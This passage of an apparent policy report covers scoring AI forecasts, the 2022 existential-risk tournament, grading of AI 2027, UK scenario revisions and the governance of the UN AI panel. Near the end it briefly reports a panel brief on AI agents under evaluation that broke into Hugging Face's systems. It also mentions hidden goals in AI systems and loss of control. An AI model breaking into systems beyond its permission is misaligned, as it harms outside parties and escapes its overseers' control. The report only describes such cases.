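A perfect score is 0 and the worst is 1. Suppose an assessor gives an 80 percent chance that most British firms will use AI in 2029, and a 30 percent chance that graduate unemployment will exceed 10 percent that year. The first happens and the second does not. The scores are (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 and (0.3 − 0)² = 0.09, for an average of 0.065. Someone who gave each a 50 percent chance would score 0.25. If the second had happened and the first had not, the assessor would have averaged 0.565.

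A good forecast needs more than calibration. If 10 of 100 countries are going to have a coup, a forecaster who gives every country a 10 percent chance is perfectly calibrated but hasn't identified which ones are in danger. The Brier score rewards both calibration and the ability to tell those countries from the rest.

Scoring forecasts against events is much less useful for rare disasters. Suppose one expert gives a 1 percent chance of an AI catastrophe by 2031, another gives 10 percent, and none occurs. Their Brier scores, where 0 is perfect, are 0.0001 and 0.01, so both look excellent. The absence of a catastrophe is only 1.1 times as likely under the first forecast as under the second (99 percent against 90), so it gives almost no reason to prefer either.

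### Tests that need not wait

Some mistakes are visible as soon as an assessment appears. If an expert thinks a danger has a 10 percent chance of striking in the next five years and will stay equally likely in each five-year period after that, she should give it a 41 percent chance of striking within 25 years, because 1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.41. If she answers 12 percent, she should be able to explain why the danger will almost vanish after the first five years.

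Assessors can also work out what should happen by 2030 if their view of 2060 is right. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* does something similar for Anthropic's shorter-term forecast. It restates the forecast precisely enough to be proved wrong and describes the progress that would have to come first. Such a milestone is informative only if people with different long-term views expect different results. The Forecasting Research Institute brought together a group that put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20 percent and a group of sceptics who put it at 0.12 percent. The two groups looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and would change their minds most. They expected the answer to one of the best questions to narrow the gap by about one percentage point out of 20.

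Back-testing means giving a model only the data available at some earlier date and comparing its projections with what followed. A model of AI adoption, for example, could use data on computer use in 1990 to project use in 2005. But the model's builders already know what happened and may have adjusted the model to fit. A growth model such as GATE could also pass a back-test on decades when machines did little office work and still be wrong about an economy in which they do nearly all of it.

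In a sensitivity analysis, assessors vary the inputs to see which conclusions change. From this they can tell which assumption to check first, but not whether an assumption is true. In an adversarial review, outsiders try to break the assessment. Sarma and colleagues want influential AI forecasting models to face the scrutiny that climate and economic models get, from institutions independent of the organisations whose futures the models predict.

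### The 2022 tournament

The best-known attempt to link short-run accuracy with long-run views is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT). According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, it ran from June to October 2022 and brought together superforecasters and experts on threats to humanity. The 89 experts and 80 superforecasters first answered alone, then in teams from their own group, then in mixed teams, and finally after seeing another team's arguments. The organisers rewarded persuasive reasoning as well as accuracy. The two groups still ended far apart. The median AI expert gave a 3 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38 percent.

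By 2025, 38 of the 172 questions had known answers, which the Forecasting Research Institute analysed in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* The table gives the probability each group had assigned to what happened in AI.

| What AI achieved | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
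| Its score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Its score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Anyone who gave the Olympiad result a 2.3 percent chance would have a Brier score of 0.95 on that question, close to the worst possible. All four outcomes depended on how quickly language models improved, so the forecasters mostly missed one trend rather than making four independent errors. They overestimated progress in some other technologies. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 to $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. They also expected machines to remove at least 30 times as much carbon dioxide from the air as the machines actually removed.

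Across all 38 questions, the experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters in both groups did no better than two simple rules, one assuming no change and the other assuming the current trend would continue. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than individual forecasts, but it still did not beat the trend rule. The rules did well partly because many questions concerned rare events or quantities that change slowly. A panel can therefore have a respectable average score while being badly wrong about AI, so assessors should report accuracy separately for each subject.

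The tournament did not show whose long-run views to trust. People who were more accurate in the short run did not give consistently higher or lower estimates of existential risk. This may be because the two groups often agreed about the near future and disagreed only about what would follow. More answers are due in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will say that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1 percent chance, and experts gave it 9 percent.

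In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored forecasts against 18 months of AI progress. Superforecasters were among those who underestimated it most, AI experts underestimated it less, and the leaders of AI companies slightly overestimated it. However, someone who always predicts rapid progress will look accurate whenever progress is rapid, so the leaders' record does not show that they would foresee a slowdown.

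### Forecasts of world politics over 25 years

Very few forecasts have been both precise enough and old enough to test over decades. In *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) scored forecasts that specialists and people from other fields had made in 1988 and 1997. The forecasters estimated which countries would declare themselves nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 they also estimated which countries' borders would change. The researchers chose slow-moving subjects to give the forecasters a reasonable chance of being accurate.

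On nuclear weapons, specialists had an average Brier score of 0.034 and the other forecasters 0.057 (lower is better). On borders, the scores were 0.097 and 0.092, so expertise gave no advantage. Accuracy fell on both subjects as forecasts extended further into the future, but the error grew about 2.5 times as fast for borders. Specialists in both subjects still beat a rule that gave every country the true average rate of change, which nobody could have known at the time.

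These results come from 13 forecasters in 1988 and 34 in 1997, who answered quickly on a scale with steps of 10 percentage points. As a result, 65 percent of their answers were zero. The scores also depend on how history turned out. Tetlock and colleagues calculated that the nuclear specialists' advantage would have been larger if Iran had acquired a bomb by 2022, and would have disappeared if there had been a nuclear war.

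Part of this should carry over to AI. Expertise may help with one outcome and not with another, so an assessor should not assume that a panel with a good record on chips will also forecast elections well. Forecasts over 25 years may also be informative about things that normally change slowly, such as which governments are accountable to voters. But the forecasters in 1997 could look up how often borders had moved. No country has automated most of its work, so there is no past rate to look up for the largest effects of AI. AI could also speed up changes that used to be slow, and the forecasts were feasible because those changes were slow.

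### Scoring *AI 2027*

The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) compares the speed of actual progress with the speed in *AI 2027*, the scenario by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025). The scenario predicted that the best score on the coding test SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72 to 85 percent by mid-2025. It rose only to 74.5 percent, less than a fifth of the predicted gain. But OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, ahead of the predicted $18 billion.

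Overall, the group put progress at about 65 percent of the predicted pace. Seven of the 15 predictions concerned computing power, so the group averaged by category to stop computing from dominating the result. Weighting every prediction equally instead gives a mean of 75 percent and a median of 84 percent. Publishing the weights with the scenario would have avoided the need to choose them afterward.

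An error in the original work mattered even more for one measure, the length of coding tasks that AI can complete. Progress ran at 66 percent of the pace shown in a graph the group had published, but the graph contained a mistake. Progress ran at 104 percent of the pace in a typical run of the group's own model. Reviewers who check the calculations before publication can therefore affect the later verdict on an assessment as much as events do.

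In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, raised the overall estimate to between 70 and 90 percent. They had also dropped some old predictions, including the mid-2025 benchmark scores, so part of the rise may come from scoring a different set. They admitted that the scenario was clearly wrong to have China's government merge the country's AI projects by mid-2026. By November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, had used METR's findings about Anthropic to calculate that AI was speeding up AI research as much as the scenario had projected for five months later. This does not contradict the August estimate, because it covers only one quantity at one company.

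The same people wrote and graded the scenario, which is a weakness, although they do not seem to have been lenient. An outside check in autumn 2025, *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025), put progress only about a month behind schedule, but it covered the predictions that were easiest to verify. *Situational Awareness: a two year scorecard* (2026) grades another forecast of AGI by 2027 and takes the useful precaution of stating in advance what evidence would reverse each verdict.

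This scoring measures how quickly events are following the scenario, but it provides little evidence about the eventual outcome. A scenario could predict every coding score correctly and still be wrong about whether people would lose control of AI.

### How the British scenarios aged

The UK's Government Office for Science listed the changes between its 2023 and June 2026 scenarios. Each score runs from 1 to 5.

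| 2023 scenario | 2026 scenario | Main changes in score | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Disappoints | Slow Burn | Adoption from 2 to 1, access from 1 to 2 | To show the lowest plausible adoption, with open models still fairly accessible |
| AI Wild West | Open Frontier | Capability from 3 to 1 | To show progress slowing instead of continuing |
| AI Disrupts the Workforce | Transformation Economy | Adoption from 3 to 5 | Widespread job losses would require many more firms to use AI |
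| AI on a Knife Edge | Take-Off | Safety from 4 to 1, cooperation from 2 to 1 | To bring out hidden goals in AI systems and the race between states |
| Unpredictable Advanced AI | Merged into Take-Off | – | The two overlapped |

Augmented Growth is new, and gives the set a more hopeful future.

Few of these changes were made because events proved the assessment wrong. Mass job losses required widespread adoption in 2023 too, so raising that score fixed an old inconsistency. Events did make outdated the assumption that AI might disappoint, which the office now considers unlikely even if the highest capabilities take longer to arrive. They also made it outdated to treat AI as a passive chatbot and the American lead as uncontested.

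The scores are a poor record of how expectations changed. The office defines them relative to the present, so a 1 for capability in 2026 may describe better AI than a 3 did in 2023. Slow Burn's score for access is also inconsistent, at 2 in the list of changes and 3 in the scenario itself. The choice of uncertainties lasted best. The office kept all five, though it made job displacement a separate sixth and moved limits such as computing power under capability. This suggests that a list of what matters can stay useful longer than a description of how it will turn out, although the office was judging its own list.

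A scenario that never happens may still help a ministry fix a weak plan, so whether a scenario helped is a separate question from whether it came true. The office says departments across government have used the 2023 set and regularly ask for it, which shows that the scenarios are in demand but not that they improve decisions. A stronger test would be to give the scenarios to a random half of policy teams before they write their plans. Reviewers who don't know which teams received them could then judge how well each plan copes with a surprise.

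### Forecasts that change the outcome

A published forecast can change the behaviour it is forecasting, an effect called reflexivity. In 1963, President John F. Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Governments then negotiated the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968, and the United States pressed allies such as South Korea and Taiwan to abandon their programmes. Fewer than ten countries had nuclear weapons by the end of the 1970s. To the extent that Kennedy's warning encouraged these efforts, it helped prevent the outcome he described.

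A forecast can also be self-fulfilling. In 1965 the engineer Gordon Moore predicted that the number of components on a chip would keep doubling every year, which he later revised to every two years. Chipmakers planned their research around this schedule, partly because they expected their rivals to keep to it, and this helped make the prediction true. Sarma and colleagues observe that AI forecasting models increasingly shape investment in AI. If a forecast of rapid progress persuades investors to fund the chips that speed progress up, its success is weaker evidence that the forecaster understood the technology.

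A warning can prompt people to prevent what it predicts, which makes a failed warning hard to interpret. Suppose an expert gives a 60 percent chance of a major AI-assisted biological attack by 2035, governments start screening orders for synthetic DNA, and no attack happens. The danger may have been exaggerated, the screening may have worked, or the world may have been lucky. The expert's Brier score is 0.36 in every case. The forecasters studied by Tetlock and colleagues overestimated the spread of nuclear weapons, and their scores cannot show how much of the error came from bad judgement rather than successful diplomacy.

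Investigators could narrow the possibilities by counting the dangerous orders that screening stopped, or by looking at countries that ignored the warning. It also helps to forecast what will happen both with and without the response, though events can test only one forecast in each pair. Lifland and colleagues now forecast how soon AI will reach certain milestones if development goes as fast as is technically feasible. Their forecast therefore won't look wrong if a new law slows development. But they could blame any delay on a slowdown unless they say beforehand what would count as one.

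### What can be tested within a few years

By about 2030, assessors can check forecasts of what AI can do, how many firms use it and whether it has reduced hiring. They can also check the near-term output of economic models. GATE's default forecast for 2027, for instance, will be easy to compare with statistics published in 2028. Over the same period, they can test whether scenarios improved a ministry's plans, if somebody records the plans before and after the scenarios are used.

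Claims about persistence take longer to test. Nobody will know before the mid-2030s whether slower hiring of young people has done lasting damage to their careers. The claim that an AI-supported government could last for a century cannot be tested this decade, but some early steps in the argument for it can be, such as the claim that surveillance lets rulers manage with fewer officials and soldiers. If an early step turns out to be false, confidence in the whole claim should fall, but confirming it would leave the later steps as uncertain as before.

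Small probabilities of unprecedented catastrophes will remain almost impossible to test, and no event can show whether welfare or freedom was the right standard of value. An assessment could list each claim with the earliest date on which evidence could count against it, and mark the claims that have no such date.

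## Organising an assessment that governments and disciplines accept

Until events test a long-term claim, a government can judge it only by how the assessors reached it. Experts face the same problem with claims from other disciplines. A historian, for example, can rarely check an economist's model.

A good procedure makes an assessment harder to dismiss. Governments that nominated experts and commented on drafts cannot easily complain that nobody consulted them. Critics who can see how the assessors weighed the evidence can dispute one step instead of rejecting the whole report.

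### Keeping the science apart from the rules

In 1955 the United Nations set up a scientific committee on the effects of atomic radiation. *Foundations of Scientific Consensus for International Cooperation* (Velasco, Fournier-Tombs et al., 2025) describes how experts nominated by 31 countries assess sources of radiation and their effects, but leave safety standards to other bodies. A government that finds a standard too strict can therefore oppose it without attacking the science. The arrangement also prevents the committee from considering economic effects or the benefits of nuclear technology, whereas a long-term assessment of AI has to cover both the economic effects and the benefits of AI.

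Agreement on facts can change what political disputes are about, though it does not end them. Velasco and colleagues give the example of genetically modified crops. After decades of studies converged on the view that approved crops were no riskier to health than conventional ones, much of the global debate moved to ethics, economics and governance.

An assessment body also needs lasting support. The radiation committee gets stable funding from the UN's regular budget, whereas the UN's climate panel depends partly on voluntary donors, who may influence its priorities. A national technology assessment office depends on a single country's support. The US Office of Technology Assessment closed, so it cannot check its past forecasts against what happened.

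### How the climate panel produces a report

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change divides the work between governments and scientists:

1. Governments help to define the questions and nominate experts.
2. The experts assess the research and write the drafts.
3. Other experts and governments review the drafts.
4. Governments approve the Summary for Policymakers line by line.

All 195 participating governments approve the summary by consensus. This gives them a stake in the result, and the panel's assessments became the scientific basis for the Paris Agreement. But it also opens the summary to political negotiation, in which governments can influence what it emphasises or softens. Oweke adds in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that approval has become harder as climate change has become more politicised.

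The whole cycle takes six to seven years. A panel that had started on that timetable when ChatGPT appeared in November 2022 would publish its report in 2028 or 2029.

Line-by-line approval would cause a further problem for an assessment of AI, because governments are among its subjects. If the experts wrote that AI surveillance helps authoritarian rulers stay in power, some of the governments asked to approve that sentence would be using such surveillance themselves.

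### Rating evidence and agreement separately

The climate panel's uncertainty language combines the quality of the evidence for a finding with how much experts agree on it. The two can differ, since experts may agree on a claim that nobody has tested properly or disagree about how to interpret a large body of good data.

An AI panel could do something similar. This example uses plain words rather than the climate panel's scale, and it splits the claim that AI is harming young people's careers into two parts.

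| Part of the claim | Evidence | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| AI has slowed the hiring of young Americans in exposed occupations | Moderate: payroll records and job postings point the same way, but these occupations also share other features, such as remote work | Moderate: some studies find no effect on graduates' unemployment or on total employment |
| The slowdown will do lasting damage to their careers | Weak: too little time has passed, and earlier economic shocks are only a rough guide | Unknown until somebody asks the experts |

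Without the split, readers might trust the second part as much as the first. Rating evidence and agreement separately also helps assessors decide what to do next. They need more research if the evidence is weak, but if experts disagree over good evidence, they need to look more closely at how each side interprets it. Agreement should add little confidence when the evidence is weak, since experts can all make the same mistake.

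### Two assessment bodies for AI

The International AI Safety Report and the UN's scientific panel have the same chair or co-chair, Yoshua Bengio, but work differently.

| | International AI Safety Report | UN scientific panel |
|---|---|---|
| Mandate | Summarise the science on the safety of advanced AI | Assess AI's opportunities, risks and impacts without recommending policies |
| Appointment | The UK commissioned the chair | The General Assembly appointed 40 members, whom the Secretary-General had chosen from over 2,600 applicants |
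| Timetable | Interim report in May 2024, full editions in January 2025 and February 2026 | Preliminary report in July 2026, then annual reports, with briefs on urgent topics |
| Review | A panel of nominees from 30 countries, the EU, the OECD and the UN advises the chair | The members control the content, and neither governments nor the UN approve it |
| Dissent | The report should explain where and why experts disagree, and can note dissenting views | The report states a "broad consensus", and no member has to endorse every point |
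| Scope | Risks at the frontier of AI capabilities | Seven domains, excluding military uses |

The *International AI Safety Report* has the clearer published rule on dissent, and its 2025 edition applied that rule to loss of control. According to e-mc2.gr's *What International AI Safety report says on jobs, climate, cyberwar and more*, some experts found loss of control implausible, some found it likely, and a third group saw a modest risk that deserved attention because the outcome would be so severe. A minister learns more from these three positions than from a sentence vague enough for all three groups to accept.

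The UN panel's process gives it a stronger claim to represent the world. According to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *FAQ*, applicants came from more than 140 countries, and no more than two members share a nationality. Its main gap is military AI, which the General Assembly's resolution excludes. The United Nations report interprets this exclusion to also cover malicious uses of chemical and biological technology where they concern the military. The panel therefore cannot assess whether AI will help one state find another's nuclear weapons, or whether a ruler with automated armed forces would still need loyal soldiers. A long-term assessment would need another body to study these questions.

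### The dispute over the UN panel's independence

A week after the UN panel's report appeared, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) at Umeå University in Sweden objected, in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, that the panel had published no method for weighing evidence, ranking topics or handling disagreement among its members. The report gives frontier AI and catastrophic risk much more attention than the everyday harms of existing systems, which matches the research interests of some of the panel's best-known members. Tucker and colleagues do not doubt those members' integrity, but without a published method, readers cannot tell whether a topic is prominent because it matters most or because of who sits on the panel.

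They also point out that the report warns against relying on developers to test their own systems, yet draws heavily on evidence from developers and people close to them. The panel may have had little choice, since outsiders often cannot get better data. It could still have marked the findings that depend on such evidence.

Their criticism of the panel's independence from governments is weaker. They say it is unclear whether states can filter the panel's reports, but the panel's FAQ already said that its findings were not subject to UN review or approval. Members have also promised not to take instructions from any government.

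Independence from industry is harder to judge. Oweke reports that four of the 40 members work mainly for large American technology companies. Members must disclose their interests, but Tucker and colleagues found no published declarations. The report names its donors (Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund) but not how much each gave or on what conditions. Among other bodies, the European Medicines Agency publishes its experts' declarations in a searchable database, while the climate panel keeps its own confidential and has a standing committee review them.

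The panel's best defence is that it had very little time. At the report's launch briefing at the United Nations, co-chair Maria Ressa said the members had written it in about a month and a half. Even so, the report was soon out of date. Ressa noted that the top score on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, had risen from 8 to 45 percent in 16 months. By November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 74.2 percent with tools, which may account for part of the rise.

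The National's *UN warns AI is advancing faster than science and regulation* (2026) reports that the panel included only findings with broad scientific consensus. Ressa called the result "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling". This caution may help governments that distrust one another accept the report, but it works poorly for unlikely, extreme outcomes. If a report contains only what all 40 members accept, one sceptic can keep out a danger that the other 39 take seriously.

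Bengio defended the panel's distance from governments. He argued that mixing facts with preferences distorts the facts, and cited the political wrangling over the climate panel's summaries. During the negotiations that created the AI panel, richer countries opposed any channel for government influence, while developing countries wanted a limited channel and a larger role in nominating experts. Oweke, who has represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, warns that complete isolation from governments can make scientific findings irrelevant to policy.

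The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) proposed that an advisory council review the annual report, to balance scientific independence with political legitimacy. It also suggested releasing shorter reports as preliminary drafts and finalising them after consulting a wider committee of experts. Governments would then get urgent findings quickly, and reviewers would still have time to correct them.

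Neither speed nor independence is a good reason for a panel to leave its method unpublished. It can describe in a few pages how it rates evidence and handles disagreement among members, and doing so would give governments no control over the findings. The climate panel's member governments agree on its rules of procedure, whereas the resolution that created the AI panel left the panel to set its own. The United Nations' *Amid Rising Global Tensions, Secretary-General Urges Trusted Scientific Guidance on Artificial Intelligence* shows that Secretary-General António Guterres expected the AI panel to establish its working methods within months of its first meeting in March.

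The panel does not appear to have published such rules since the criticism in July, but its later work is clearer about what the evidence supports. *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026) announced the panel's first brief on 21 September. The brief examines how AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It separates what the incident shows from what might happen with more capable agents. It does not predict a severe loss of control, but it does not treat the uncertainty as reassuring either. The panel released the brief unedited to save time, and Oweke notes that such briefs get less scientific scrutiny than annual reports.

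*UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties* (Ahmed, 2026) reported in September that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic. Such ties do not show that any finding is wrong. Tucker and colleagues had already proposed remedies, including published declarations, a committee that can exclude members from decisions where they have a conflict of interest, and pooled funding, so that no donor's money is tied to a particular report. The annual report due in May 2027 will show whether the panel has adopted any of them.

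### Getting disciplines to work together

Experts from different fields may disagree about the same risk. In *Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues, 2026), 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics rated four scenarios, including the erosion of people's skills and human extinction. Governance researchers rated the scenarios as more imminent than technical researchers did, although the groups largely agreed on the scenarios' severity. Bo and colleagues think the difference fits governance researchers' habit of anticipating risks before they fully appear.

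Governance and technical researchers may also mean different things by "imminent". A danger five years away is close for someone drafting a law that will take four years to pass, but distant for someone whose models are obsolete within months. The survey cannot show which explanation is right. It is also weak evidence about whole disciplines, because it included only 25 governance and 32 technical researchers, many of them recruited through one conference.

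Shared definitions would remove some of this confusion. Asking how likely an event is by 2031 gets more comparable answers than asking whether it is imminent.

Each discipline also needs to produce results that the others can use. An economist cannot put a benchmark score into a model of wages. Before the work starts, computer scientists could agree to estimate the share of work tasks that AI will be able to do in each year. Economists could use that to estimate the share of national income that goes to wages, and political scientists could then examine what happens to governments that depend less on taxing workers. Each group should pass on its full range of estimates. If the computer scientists think AI will do between 20 and 70 percent of tasks but pass on only the central figure of 45, the final result will look more certain than it is.

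Disagreements about methods are harder to resolve. Technical researchers in the survey collaborated least across disciplines and saw less advantage in studying people directly than researchers who focus on AI's social effects did. Some of the doubts that Bo and colleagues heard in 17 interviews were reasonable. For example, many trials are poorly designed, and developers may replace a model before its trial ends. Others came from unfamiliarity with qualitative research, such as long interviews with a few people.

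Funding also affects what evidence exists. One interviewee lost a grant and could not run a $300,000 study of how people interact with AI. Another estimated that computational research costs less than $1,000 a paper. A panel that only summarises published research will therefore find many more computer tests than studies of people, and it should not treat the larger number of papers as stronger evidence about society. Researchers in every discipline carried out fewer studies of people than the value they placed on them would suggest, so funding might do more than persuasion to correct the imbalance.

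When disciplines still disagree, a panel could have both sides write down together whether they differ over a definition, a value or a fact. They can settle a definition themselves, but no scientific procedure can settle a difference in values. If they differ over a fact, each side should say what result would change its mind. If no such result arrives before the deadline, the report should give both positions and the evidence for each.

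### What the public can decide

Values enter an assessment even before the experts weigh evidence. McNeil (2026) argues in *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration, But UN's Vision Entrenches It* that deciding what counts as an opportunity or a risk is political, whatever a panel's mandate says. The UN report treats the spread of AI to poorer countries largely as an opportunity, while McNeil worries that it will make them more dependent on foreign companies. If he is right, Bengio's separation of facts from preferences cannot be complete, because a panel has to choose what to study.

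It would be good to involve the public in that choice. A panel could select several hundred people at random from different countries, brief them on the possible outcomes, and ask which ones matter most and whether to judge them by welfare or freedom. Random selection would help because volunteers tend to have stronger views than other people. The participants would not vote on factual questions, such as whether AI has slowed hiring. The experts would have to explain in public why they left out any outcome the participants considered important.

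Many of the people with the most at stake in a long-term assessment are not yet born and could not take part in such an exercise, so somebody would have to argue on their behalf.

People outside the research community can also supply evidence. The UN's biodiversity panel considers Indigenous and local knowledge alongside published science. AI assessors have a similar need. For example, the UN report describes machine translations into Tigrinya, a language with 7 to 9 million speakers, that turned "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides". Assessors who worked only in English could easily miss such an error. When the General Assembly appointed the AI panel, Iran insisted that developing countries must have a voice, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*. But Velasco and colleagues note that reconciling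 different kinds of knowledge makes the biodiversity panel's work more complex. The AI panel has one year for each assessment, compared with about three for the biodiversity panel.
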